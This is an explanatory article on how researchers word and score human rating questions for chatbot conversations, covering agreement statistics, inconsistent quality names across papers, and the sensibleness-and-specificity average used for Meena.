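# Choosing and phrasing human rating questions for conversational quality: sensibleness, specificity, engagingness and humanness

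## What does a question about conversational quality ask a rater to do?

Human evaluation of conversation means asking people to judge how well a speaker, usually a chatbot, converses. A researcher shows someone a reply or a whole conversation, or lets them chat with the system, and then asks a question such as "Does this reply make sense?", "How interesting was your partner?" or "Which of these two speakers sounds more human?" The researcher adds up the answers to compare systems. The people who answer are called raters or annotators, and most are crowdworkers, recruited online and paid by the task. The method is still in wide use. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected judgements from 23,404 people on 28 large language models, the text-generating programs behind current chatbots.

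The totals depend on what raters think they are judging, and therefore on how the question is worded. Raters judge many different qualities across studies, and even similarly worded questions can require them to do very different things.

### Why people do the rating

Researchers can evaluate some conversational programs without asking people for ratings. If a program books flights, they can count the flights it booked correctly. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) distinguishes such goal-oriented dialogue from chitchat, which has no precise goal that a computer could check. It gives the example of "What are you doing tonight?", which has many possible answers that share almost no words.

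Because a message can have many reasonable replies, scoring a reply automatically by the words it shares with a human-written reference reply is unreliable. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) found that many common metrics did not correlate strongly with human judgement, and argued that word-overlap metrics would need too many reference replies to cover the reasonable answers. They hoped that a model trained on human ratings might do better. But they also acknowledged that training a model to judge replies well might be no easier than building a good chatbot, in which case researchers would have to "always use human evaluations" alongside rougher measures.

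Language models now act as judges, with mixed results. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026), people compared spoken conversations about booking or changing a flight. Individual raters agreed with the others on which speaker sounded more human in 86.7% of pairs. Always picking the shorter conversation matched the raters' choice in 60.4% of pairs, and most of the automatic judges did no better. These judges were open models of at most about 30 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest models. Studies of automatic judges still need human answers to check them against.

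### The parts of a question

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I repotted my tomatoes on Saturday and now half of them are drooping." The chatbot answers, "They often droop for a few days after a move. Did you water them?" The person says, "A little, I was afraid of drowning them," and the chatbot replies, "It is good to be careful." Here are four questions a researcher could ask about this exchange.

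| Question | Referent | Quality named | Answer format | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot's last reply make sense here? | a response | sensibleness | yes/no | a reader |
| How much did you enjoy talking to this partner? | a speaker | engagingness | Likert item, 1 to 4 | the participant |
| Which of these two speakers sounds more like a person? | two speakers | humanness | pairwise comparison | a reader |
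| How good was this conversation overall? | the whole conversation | overall quality | Likert item, 1 to 5 | the participant |

The referent is what the question is about. In the first question, it is six words from the chatbot, and the rest of the chatbot's behaviour matters only as context. The last question also covers what the human says, so a dull human partner could lower the score. To avoid this, Li and colleagues highlight one speaker in each conversation, print the other in grey, and ask raters to judge only the highlighted speaker.

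Changing a few words in a question can change what the rater judges. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, asked some raters "Which next response from your partner sounds more human?" and others "Which speaker sounds more human?" Both groups judged humanness, but the first compared two candidate replies in the middle of a chat, while the second read two finished conversations and formed an impression of each speaker.

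A rating question covers either one aspect of conversational quality, such as sensibleness, or overall quality. The reply "It is good to be careful" would probably pass on sensibleness. It would do worse on specificity, meaning whether a reply is particular to its context, because it would fit many other conversations.

Answer formats differ in what they demand of the rater. For a yes/no question, the rater must decide how odd a reply can be and still make sense. For a Likert item, a question answered on a short ordered scale, the rater needs a personal standard for what counts as a 3. Raters differ in that standard, and the first system they see can shift it. Smith and colleagues found that scores from raters who saw one model at a time depended heavily on the day they were collected, so they ran all four models simultaneously. Scales also vary between studies. In *Towards Unified Dialogue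 System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) found nine papers that rated fluency, on scales of 0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10.

In a pairwise comparison, raters don't need a private standard because they only have to say which of two speakers or responses has more of the quality. But the answer is relative, so one of two very bad chatbots can still win, and comparing every pair among 28 systems takes 378 match-ups. Researchers must also decide whether to allow ties. Li and colleagues force a choice. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, allowed ties when they asked which of two replies was better, and raters chose a tie in 27% to 39% of cases.

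The last column of the table separates participant ratings, given by the person who took part in the conversation, from reader ratings, given by someone who only reads it. Only the tomato grower knows whether the chat was enjoyable. A reader asked about enjoyment has to imagine being the grower or answer a different question, such as whether the conversation is enjoyable to read.

### Single turns, whole dialogues and live conversation

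A turn-level rating applies to a single response, and a dialogue-level rating applies to the whole conversation. A rater who marks both of the chatbot's replies above as sensible has given two turn-level ratings. Their average may differ from the rating the same person would give the whole conversation, because repetition and self-contradiction only appear across turns and people may weigh the turns unevenly. When Smith and colleagues collected both kinds of rating from the same participants, the later turns predicted the final score better than the early ones, which suggests that raters remember the end best.

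The two levels can even seem to give opposite results. *DynaEval* (2021) cites a 2020 study by Mehri and Eskenazi in which chatbots beat humans on several turn-level ratings, including interestingness and specificity, but scored far below humans on dialogue-level ratings such as coherence and likability. Raters also judged different qualities at each level, so the study can't show that the level alone caused the reversal.

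Researchers also choose whether to evaluate the system in a live conversation. In static evaluation, they take a fixed context, often from an existing dataset, have the system produce a response, and ask people to rate it. In interactive evaluation, people rate responses from a live conversation, where each reply affects what comes next. Ghandeharioun and colleagues give an example of a problem that static evaluation can miss. Their chatbot answered the line "you're weird" with "i'm sorry", which looks polite in isolation. But in a live chat, the same system had already apologised twice in its previous reply, so the participant saw repeated apologies that a static rater would not see.

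Researchers have used turn-level questions in interactive evaluation and dialogue-level questions in static evaluation. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) used the same two turn-level questions, on sensibleness and specificity, in static evaluation and in live chats of 14 to 28 turns. In *ComperDial* (2024), a model responds at seven points in a pre-written dialogue, and the evaluator gives the seven responses one overall score, then marks reasons for any low score.

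A rating made from the log of a live chat is a reader rating, even though the conversation was interactive. The instructions also affect what raters have to do. Adiwardana's team told participants beforehand that they would be talking to an experimental chatbot, whereas the judge in a typical Turing test has to work out whether the partner is a machine. The same question about humanness would therefore be a different task for those participants than for a Turing test judge.

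### Agreement, with and without chance

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different raters give the same answer about the same material. Suppose two raters label the same 100 responses. They agree that 70 are sensible and 10 are not, so their raw agreement is 80%. They disagree on the other 20, with each rater calling 10 of them sensible.

Part of that would have happened anyway. Each rater said "sensible" 80 times out of 100. If they had handed out labels at that rate without reading anything, they would both have said "sensible" to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the responses and both "not sensible" to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $A_o$ for the observed agreement and $A_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

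$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

The raters' agreement was 12 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance.

The correction for chance matters most when one answer dominates. If the raters had agreed on 40 sensible and 40 not sensible responses, and their 20 disagreements had split evenly, raw agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.6. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an extreme case. If 95% of items belong to one category, chance alone produces about 90.5% agreement, so an observed 90% is slightly worse than guessing. A sensibleness question has this problem when the system being rated nearly always makes sense.

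It helps to calculate agreement separately for each answer. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, recommend this for medical tests, where the rare result is often the important one. In the first example above, the raters agree on 70 out of an average of 80 uses of "sensible" (87.5%), but on only 10 out of an average of 20 uses of "not sensible" (50%). The low agreement on "not sensible" is a concern if the ratings are meant to find a chatbot's failures.

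Cohen's kappa in its basic form is for two raters and weights all disagreements equally. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and it lets the researcher weight disagreements by how serious they are. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If the weight is the squared distance between ratings, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1, and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. For the 100 labelled responses, with all disagreements weighted equally, alpha is 0.378, which differs very slightly from kappa because alpha corrects for sample size.

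Under a common guideline, even tentative conclusions require an alpha above 0.67, and ratings of conversation often fall short of that. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) reports alphas of 0.61 for the relevance of a reply and 0.38 for its interestingness in conversations with recommender chatbots. In an older dataset, the alphas for the same two qualities were only 0.53 and 0.21. Agreement therefore varies with the quality being rated, and for the same quality it can vary a good deal with the material and the raters.

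### Can a reader stand in for the participant?

Usually only one person had the conversation with the chatbot, so researchers can't measure agreement between participants, but they can compare the participant's rating with a reader's. Finch and Choi took 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, a university chatbot competition, with twenty at each overall rating from 1 to 5. One of the two researchers rated the same conversations as a reader. Agreement between the reader and the participants (kappa) was 0.13 on the five-point scale, and only 0.22 after they reduced the ratings to low (1 or 2) and high (3 to 5). The reader was harsher, putting 56 conversations in the low group compared with the participants' 40.

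This is suggestive, but with only one reader, we can't separate the effect of reading from that reader's own judgment. Two participants, if there could be two, might have disagreed nearly as much.

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, used many more readers. They collected 1,053 evaluations of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and told the readers to take the perspective of the person seeking a film. Alpha was 0.28 for the accuracy of the recommendations and 0.14 for humanness. Averaging about five readers per conversation raised the estimated reliability from 0.30 to 0.69 for accuracy and from 0.12 to 0.41 for humanness. The study had no ratings from the original film seekers, so it shows how much readers agree with each other but not whether their average rating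 matches what the seeker felt.

### Sensitivity and validity

Sensitivity is how readily a question detects a real difference between two systems with a given number of ratings. Smith and colleagues express it as the hours of rating work needed to reach a statistically significant result. A question can have high agreement but low sensitivity, or the reverse. If two chatbots always make sense, raters will agree perfectly about sensibleness, but the question will never distinguish the systems, even if one is much more enjoyable to talk to. Now suppose 55% of people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B. Two randomly chosen people will give the same answer only 50.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, yet a thousand independent answers would be enough to show that A is ahead.

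Ties are a rough measure of the same thing. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, each participant sent the same messages to two models side by side, for at least three turns, and then compared them on five questions. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, and 10% of the time on the overall winner. A question with a tie rate as high as 65% needs more ratings to rank the models. But the tie rate doesn't show whether the wording was vague, the models were equally trustworthy, or the chosen topics never tested trust.

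A question is valid if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. If every rater took "Which speaker sounds more human?" to mean "Which speaker writes more?", the raters would agree almost perfectly, but their answers would measure length rather than humanness.

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, as Artstein and Poesio illustrate with two witnesses who share a prejudice. Li and colleagues, who choose question wordings by how much raters agree, accept that high agreement does not guarantee that raters read a question as intended. Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because its meaning depends on the question. If raters disagree about whether a reply makes sense, this suggests that someone has made a mistake or that the instructions are unclear. But two people can disagree about whether a chatbot is fun to talk to without either of them being mistaken.

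Asking about more aspects doesn't by itself fix the problem. The readers in the film study answered 18 items, and Müller and colleagues found that many answers rose and fell together, as if one general impression of the conversation had influenced them all. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Satisfaction, trust and the intention to use the system again were the most closely correlated, so a reader's "trust" score in that study may be a poor measure of trust in particular.

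## Which qualities do studies ask about, and do the same names mean the same thing?

The name of an aspect is a poor guide to what raters judged, because researchers have used the same name for different qualities and different names for the same quality. Many also did not report the question they asked. Finch and Choi documented this problem for chatbots by comparing the definitions in 20 papers from 2018 to 2020.

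### One name, several meanings

Two of the 20 papers had no human evaluation, and two asked raters for a preference without naming a quality. The other 16 used 21 different names for the qualities they asked about, and 11 of those names appeared in only one paper. Fluency was the most common, in nine papers, followed by informativeness in four. Engagingness, humanness and sensibleness appeared once each. Of the 120 possible pairs of these 16 papers, only 18 share a name other than fluency.

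Papers that use the same name for a quality may not ask raters the same question about it. One of the three papers that rated "consistency" defined it as whether the reply is "fluent and grammatical". Other papers used almost the same definition for grammaticality and for readability. In Finch and Choi's proposed list of aspects, consistency means that the chatbot doesn't contradict other information about itself. A chatbot that claims to have two sisters and later calls itself an only child could get full marks for consistency under the first definition and fail under Finch and Choi's.

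The term "fluency" is similarly unclear. Depending on the paper, raters judged whether a response was understandable, "fluent and natural", or grammatically correct. These judgments can differ, because people understand plenty of ungrammatical sentences and a grammatical sentence can sound stilted.

Finch and Choi also found six names for whether a response fits what came before it (relevance, appropriateness, coherence, context coherence, logic and sensibleness) and merged them all into relevance. They merged specificity and diversity into informativeness, emotion and empathy into emotional understanding, and humanness into overall quality. They set aside correctness and knowledge relevance, which suit only chatbots that draw on a store of facts. This left eight aspects: grammaticality, relevance, informativeness, emotional understanding, engagingness, consistency, proactivity (appropriately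 moving the conversation to other topics) and overall quality.

Some of these mergers combine qualities that don't always occur together. In the tomato conversation from the previous section, the chatbot's question "Did you water them?" is specific to the context, but it isn't informative by one surveyed paper's definition because it gives the grower no new information. The reply "It is good to be careful" is relevant to the grower's fear of overwatering, but it probably wouldn't meet one paper's definition of context coherence, which also required a response to guide the utterances that follow.

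The surveyed paper that used the name "engagingness" defined it as whether the response includes interesting content. Finch and Choi's definition also requires the response to fulfil the goals the user implies. A witty reply that ignored a request for gardening advice would score well under the first definition and badly under the second.

### Trying out the eight aspects

Finch and Choi applied their list to the 100 Alexa Prize conversations described earlier. The researcher who rated overall quality as a reader also rated the other seven aspects from 1 to 5. Relevance and proactivity were most clearly related to overall quality. Average relevance rose from 1.94 in the conversations the researcher rated worst overall to 4.33 in those rated best, and average proactivity rose from 1.64 to 3.00. When Finch and Choi sorted the conversations by the participants' overall ratings instead, the rises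 were smaller, from 2.20 to 3.30 for relevance and from 1.95 to 2.85 for proactivity.

Grammaticality fell slightly, from 5.00 to 4.33, as the researcher's overall rating rose. Finch and Choi think this is probably because better conversations tended to be longer and cover more topics, which gave the chatbot more chances to make a mistake. They could conclude little about consistency or emotional understanding because the chatbot scored close to 5 for consistency and close to 1 for emotional understanding in almost every conversation.

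This is thin evidence about which aspects matter. Only three conversations received the researcher's top overall rating. The researcher also gave both the overall ratings and the aspect ratings, so a halo effect could explain why the aspect ratings matched the researcher's overall ratings better than the participants'. Finch and Choi suggest that being able to look back over earlier turns made the relationship clearer. They call the findings preliminary, mainly because the researcher and the participants agreed so little about overall quality.

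### Missing definitions and missing questions

The confusion extends well beyond chatbots. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 165 papers on systems that generate text, published in two specialist conference series between 2000 and 2019. The systems included summarisers and systems that turn data into text, and 21 of the papers covered dialogue systems. The papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single aspect, and used 204 different names for these aspects. When Howcroft and colleagues grouped the evaluations by what raters had apparently judged, 71 distinct aspects remained.

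Fluency again had the most meanings. It stood for 15 aspects or combinations of aspects, including grammaticality, readability and resemblance to human writing. Readability had 10 meanings, coherence eight and naturalness six.

Many papers left out the information needed to tell what a name meant. They gave no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations (58%) and no question or prompt for 311 (65%). For 98 evaluations, they didn't even name the quality. Among the available prompts, Howcroft and colleagues found 50 that covered several qualities at once. They give the example of measuring fluency by asking how grammatical and readable a text is. Two raters who agree about both the grammar and the readability can still answer differently if they weigh them differently.

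The figures of 71 and 15 are uncertain because the researchers struggled to agree on what each paper had measured. In a test on ten papers, nine annotators working alone identified the aspects with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.12. Alpha was 0.19 for pairs who first agreed on a joint answer and 0.25 for the five most consistent individuals. The team revised its guidelines once more before the final count but did not test agreement again. Different annotators might therefore arrive at different totals. The low agreement also supports the main finding, since these specialists spent 25 to 30 minutes on each paper and still often disagreed about what its raters had judged.

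### Eighteen qualities rated on the same conversations

Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, asked the same raters about 18 separate qualities rather than merging them. They used 124 conversations: 40 between a person and Google's Meena chatbot, 44 between a person and an older chatbot called Mitsuku, and 40 between two people. Researchers can use the human ratings in the resulting dataset, FED ("fine-grained evaluation of dialog"), to test automatic metrics.

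Five crowdworkers rated each conversation. They first judged three responses on eight qualities: whether each was interesting, engaging, specific, relevant, correct (rather than based on a misunderstanding), semantically appropriate, understandable and fluently written. They then judged the speaker over the whole conversation on ten more: coherence, recovery from errors, consistency, diversity, depth, likeability, understanding of the user, flexibility, informativeness and inquisitiveness. They could answer "no", "somewhat", "yes" or "not applicable", except that understandability and consistency had no "somewhat" option. At both levels, they also gave an overall impression from 1 to 5.

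The reported correlations overstate how much the five raters agreed. For 16 of the 18 qualities, individual answers had a correlation of between 0.68 and 0.84 with the average answer. Before calculating these correlations, Mehri and Eskenazi dropped the answer furthest from the average if it was more than half a standard deviation away. Whenever five answers are not all the same, the furthest one is further away than that, so the rule removed an answer every time the raters disagreed.

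Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a regression that predicted the overall impression from the other answers, to see which qualities mattered most. For single responses, the most important were relevance (18.1%), interestingness (16.2%) and fluency (14.3%), while engagingness was the least important (7.5%). For whole conversations, the weights were much more even, from 7.9% for consistency to 12.0% for likeability.

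Mehri and Eskenazi calculated these percentages with a softmax, which gives every quality a positive share even if its regression weight is zero. The percentages therefore show the order of the qualities better than the size of their effects. A regression also divides credit between overlapping questions, so the figure for engagingness may be low only because the question about interestingness measured most of the same thing.

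FED is also the source of the reversal described in the previous section, in which chatbots beat humans on single responses but not on whole conversations. Most of the questions differed between the two levels, but workers rated their overall impression at both, and those ratings reversed too. Meena averaged 4.19 and humans 3.85 for single responses, but for whole conversations Meena averaged 4.11 and humans 4.60. Asking about different aspects at each level therefore isn't the only cause of the reversal.

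### Questionnaires from 2025 and 2026

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation, about a quarter of them on dialogue. The share of papers with a human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. By 2025, 46% used a language model as a judge.

In human evaluations of dialogue, coherence was the most common aspect over the period, while engagingness and appropriateness most distinguished dialogue from other tasks. Use of fluency and informativeness declined sharply, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the general improvement in language models. Helpfulness and non-toxicity were prominent only when the judge was a language model. For this survey, language models sorted the aspects into categories, and two people who checked a sample gave the sorting average scores of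 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. The difficulties Howcroft and colleagues had are still a reason to treat the totals as approximate.

The same name can mean different things in different questionnaires. For *DocTalk*, Lee, Bonab and colleagues (2025) created artificial conversations from Wikipedia articles and had five annotators check a sample. The annotators judged naturalness by whether a conversation felt natural and cohesive, "resembling an information seeking conversation between a human and a LLM". An assistant can therefore sound like an AI system and still count as natural, whereas in some of the older papers that Howcroft and colleagues examined, naturalness meant resemblance to a human. The specificity question in *DocTalk* applies to the user's messages, so its score of 0.96 out of 1 doesn't measure how specific the assistant's replies were.

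Definitions of engagingness vary just as much. *Interpersonal Memory Matters* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a chatbot that brings up topics from earlier chats. It defines engagingness as how well the chatbot responds to the user's personal attributes, preferences and interests, which is close to what the chatbot was designed to do. On the main test set, GPT-4's single responses scored higher on this measure than the chatbot's, at 0.50 against 0.34 on a scale of 0 to 2. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 did this by repeatedly returning to old topics, which could seem unnatural. Their "overall quality" measure covers only smooth topic changes, coherence and consistency with the context, so it is narrower than its name suggests. The raters' kappa was 0.63 for engagingness and 0.69 for overall quality, partly because they had to redo any daily batch with agreement below 0.6.

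Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *PsyProbe*, used "engagement intention" differently, to mean whether a conversation made participants want to continue and explore their concerns further. Their 27 participants each talked to a basic GPT chatbot, a specialised counselling chatbot and a human counsellor. The participants also rated coherence, fluency, naturalness, empathy and safety from 1 to 5. Average fluency was similar for all three, between 4.08 and 4.39, but naturalness ranged from 2.87 for the basic chatbot to 4.19 for the human. The participants evidently saw fluency and naturalness as different qualities, although some older papers had combined them.

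Empathy already appeared in Finch and Choi's survey, but other qualities reflect newer uses of chatbots. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured trust through the quality of the chatbot's information and its impartiality. Participants rated statements such as "The advice given by the chatbot seemed credible" on a seven-point agreement scale. They trusted a chatbot that always disagreed with them less than one that was balanced or always agreed, even though they often thought its reasoning was stronger. *LLM-Rubric* (2025), which deals with assistants for office work, adds citation quality and dialogue efficiency. It also includes a humanness question about the user's messages, to screen out unconvincing artificial conversations.

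Authors still differ in how much of the wording they print. Lee and colleagues published their whole questionnaire, and Wu and colleagues published their full annotation guidelines. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) prints the items about participants' impressions of the model in an appendix. Song and colleagues quote example items in their description of the method. In its method description, *PsyProbe* defines engagement intention but only names the other five participant ratings.

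The table gives one published wording for each of the main aspects. Some are questions, while others are statements or definitions for raters to apply.

| Aspect | One wording | Referent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | "Whether the response makes sense given the context" | a response | Adiwardana and colleagues, as summarised by Finch and Choi |
| Specificity | "Is the response generic or specific to the conversation?" | a response | Mehri and Eskenazi |
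| Relevance | "Is the response relevant to the conversation?" | a response | Mehri and Eskenazi |
| Fluency | "Is the response fluently written?" | a response | Mehri and Eskenazi |
| Interestingness | "To the average person, is the response interesting?" | a response | Mehri and Eskenazi |
| Engagingness | "Is the response engaging?" | a response | Mehri and Eskenazi |
| Emotional understanding | "Responses indicate an understanding of the user's current emotional state" | a speaker's responses | Finch and Choi |
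| Consistency | "Is the system consistent in the information it provides throughout the conversation?" | a speaker | Mehri and Eskenazi |
| Likeability | "Does the system display a likeable personality?" | a speaker | Mehri and Eskenazi |
| Humanness | "Which speaker sounds more human?" | two speakers | Smith and colleagues |
| Trust | "The advice given by the chatbot seemed credible" | a speaker's advice | Song and colleagues |
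| Citation quality | How far "the claims made by the assistant are backed by reliable sources" | a speaker's claims | *LLM-Rubric* |
| Naturalness | "Does the conversation feel natural and cohesive" (opening words) | the whole conversation | Lee and colleagues |
| Overall quality | "Overall impression of the dialog?" | the whole conversation | Mehri and Eskenazi |

### Comparing results between papers

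An unusual definition does limited harm within a single study if raters judge every system by the same question, because the results still rank the systems on whatever that question measures. It causes problems when someone compares or combines results from different papers.

The counselling chatbot in *PsyProbe* scored 3.72 out of 5 for naturalness, and the conversations in *DocTalk* scored 0.79 out of 1. These scores wouldn't be comparable even if they were converted to the same scale, because the *PsyProbe* raters had just discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, while the *DocTalk* raters read artificial conversations and compared them with typical exchanges between a person and a language model.

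When studies use different names for one quality, the problem is harder to notice. Someone looking for earlier results on relevance may miss papers that call it appropriateness or logic, and two studies that confirm each other may seem unrelated.

Researchers judge automatic metrics by how well they correlate with human ratings, so inconsistent names can also distort these tests. Suppose the fluency ratings in one dataset are about grammar and those in another are about sounding natural. A metric that detects grammatical errors could do well on the first dataset and badly on the second. This would look like a failure to generalise, even though the raters had answered different questions.

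Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020) conclude in *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods* that it is generally unclear which evaluations should give similar results for the same outputs. This also makes it hard to check a study by repeating it. If a second team gets different ratings and doesn't know how the original question was worded, it can't tell whether the first result was a fluke or its own raters answered a different question.

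Howcroft and colleagues recommend that authors report the name and definition of each aspect, the exact question, the possible answers and the full instructions. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) provides a form for recording such details, with multiple-choice questions where possible.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that there still appears to be no standard set of aspects for evaluating language models, possibly because industries and purposes differ so much. That explanation is plausible, since a counselling chatbot needs a question about empathy and an office assistant needs one about citations. But researchers can publish their questions without agreeing on a standard set. For example, the specificity score in *DocTalk* is easy to misread, but readers can see from the published question that it applies to the user.

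## How are sensibleness and specificity asked about and scored?

Many later questions about sensibleness and specificity are based on two yes/no questions that a Google team wrote in 2020 to evaluate Meena, a chatbot trained on public social media conversations. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, the team had crowdworkers answer both questions about each response and averaged the results into one score, the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA).

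### Two questions in a fixed order

The rater first decides whether the response makes sense in context. The response fails if anything seems off, whether "confusing, illogical, out of context, or factually wrong". Contradictions also fail, such as "I don't like movies" from a speaker who has just said that they mostly like sci-fi films.

The rater decides whether a response is specific to the context only if it makes sense; otherwise, it automatically counts as not specific. In the team's example, someone says "I love tennis." The reply "That's nice" is not specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations, but "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is.

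The Meena paper describes these questions but does not reproduce the raters' instructions. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) prints the full instructions for a later Google chatbot. They contain the same tennis example and the same four kinds of fault, so they are probably close to what Meena's raters read. They also tell raters to assume that the excerpt is everything the two speakers have ever said to each other. For sensibleness, the rule is "If in doubt, choose Does not make sense." Likewise, a reply that seems "at all generic" is not specific.

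Borderline replies fail under these rules about doubt, so the percentages lean low. A team that told its raters to give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt would get higher scores for the same replies.

### From labels to a score

Sensibleness is the percentage of all responses that raters label sensible, and specificity is the percentage they label specific. SSA is the mean of the two:

$$\text{SSA} = \frac{\text{sensibleness} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

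Because of the fixed order, this is the same as giving each response no points if it makes no sense, half a point if it is sensible but generic, and one point if it is sensible and specific. In the tomato conversation, the chatbot's reply about drooping would earn one point and "It is good to be careful" would earn half a point, for an SSA of 75%.

Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot to show why sensibleness alone is not enough. It answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters labelled 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot that the team considered clearly more human-like. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, so SSA ranks DialoGPT higher. The table gives the team's results for several systems of the time. The last column, calculated from the sensibleness and specificity columns, is the share of sensible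 responses that were also specific.

| Speaker | Evaluation and raters | Sensibleness | Specificity | SSA | Specific among sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | static, readers | 70% | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| DialoGPT | static, readers | 62% | 39% | 51% | 63% |
| Humans | static, readers | 94% | 69% | 82% | 73% |
| DialoGPT | interactive, participants | 57% | 39% | 48% | 68% |
| Cleverbot | interactive, participants | 68% | 45% | 56% | 66% |
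| Mitsuku | interactive, readers | 72% | 40% | 56% | 56% |
| XiaoIce | interactive, readers | 45% | 17% | 31% | 38% |
| Humans | interactive, readers | 97% | 75% | 86% | 77% |

Specificity can never exceed sensibleness, so a low specificity score may just mean that many of the chatbot's replies don't make sense. In live chats, Cleverbot scored 45% for specificity and DialoGPT 39%, but for both chatbots about two-thirds of the replies that made sense were specific. DialoGPT scored lower because fewer of its replies made sense, not because its sensible replies were blander.

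Averaging also allows very different chatbots to tie. Mitsuku and Cleverbot both scored 56%, although Mitsuku made sense more often and was specific less often. Cleverbot seemed to the researchers to border on nonsense more often and to lack a consistent personality. Whether livelier replies make up for this depends on the user, but SSA always weights the two percentages equally. Anyone comparing systems therefore needs both percentages as well as the average.

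The interactive scores also come from two procedures. People who chatted with DialoGPT, Cleverbot and the basic version of Meena labelled the replies themselves. For Mitsuku, XiaoIce and the conversations between humans, five independent readers labelled each turn and the majority decided. A majority vote tends to push percentages away from 50%. If each of five readers had a 75% chance of calling a reply specific, the majority would call it specific 90% of the time. Some of the gap between humans at 86% and basic Meena at 72% could therefore come from the difference in labelling.

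### Noisy labels and a stable average

On average, raters agreed on sensibleness 76% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha 0.42) and on specificity 66% of the time (alpha 0.30). These figures come from static evaluations of different versions of Meena, each with 1,477 responses and five raters per response. The alphas imply that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement on sensibleness and 51% on specificity, so raters agreed only 15 to 17 percentage points more often than expected by chance.

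Both alphas are well below the guideline of 0.67 mentioned earlier. Adiwardana and colleagues considered the agreement reasonable because the questions are subjective and they used the labels only in aggregate. They had some evidence that the average was stable even though individual labels were noisy. When they evaluated the same version of Meena seven times in each mode, with fresh responses each time, the standard deviation of SSA was 2 percentage points in static evaluation and 1 in interactive evaluation. A stable average doesn't prove that the score is valid, and neither would high agreement, because the score would be just as stable if most raters overlooked factual errors every time.

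For XiaoIce, raters agreed more often about specificity (81%) than about sensibleness (77%). Alpha was nevertheless lower for specificity (0.40, against 0.54 for sensibleness) because one answer dominated, with 83% of the replies rated not specific.

The team chose these two questions after several rounds of pilot studies, which it ran before testing any chatbot. It reports that crowdworkers found the pair easy to understand, that additional questions added no information, and that more subjective questions lowered agreement. But it didn't publish the rejected questions or the pilot results, so other researchers can't tell how close the decision was. The finding about additional questions may also apply only to the replies in the pilots. Two years later, the *LaMDA* team, which included several of the same researchers, decided it needed a third question.

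### Does SSA track human-likeness?

Adiwardana and colleagues present SSA as a proxy for human-likeness. To test this, they repeated the static evaluation but asked crowdworkers whether each response was "human-like", meaning that a human might give it in that context. They then plotted each system's SSA against its human-likeness score, and a straight line accounted for 96% of the variation in the scores (R-squared = 0.96).

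The plot contains only a handful of points, one for humans and the rest for chatbots. This is enough to show that SSA and the direct question rank very unequal systems in much the same order, but it is weak evidence on whether SSA could separate two similar chatbots. A high R-squared is easy to get when a few points range from weak chatbots to real people, and the human point at the far end strongly affects the fitted line. A correlation between system averages also doesn't show that raters judged the same individual responses to be sensible, specific and human-like.

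Sensibleness alone had an R-squared of 0.99, compared with 0.96 for SSA and 0.89 for specificity alone. With so few points, the difference between 0.99 and 0.96 may mean nothing, but the check still gives no reason to add specificity to the measure. That makes sense given the wording, because a human might well say "I don't know", so a generic reply can pass as human-like. The case for specificity rests on GenericBot and on the view that a good chatbot shouldn't be bland. The researchers list SSA's penalty for boring and vague replies as an advantage over the direct question, so to that extent SSA departs from human-likeness on purpose.

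### What the two questions leave out or run together

Factual errors and incoherence count as the same failure on the sensibleness question. In one of the published conversations, Meena recommended the films *12 Angry Men* and *In Bruges*, then named Kristen Stewart and Ben Affleck as the main characters. Cleverbot, asked for its favourite island, replied "Daniel I like frites." Both replies should fail, the first for a factual error and the second for incoherence, but a developer could not tell from the score which problem to fix. Adiwardana and colleagues suggest that future work could split sensibleness into parts such as consistency, common sense, relevance and basic factual correctness.

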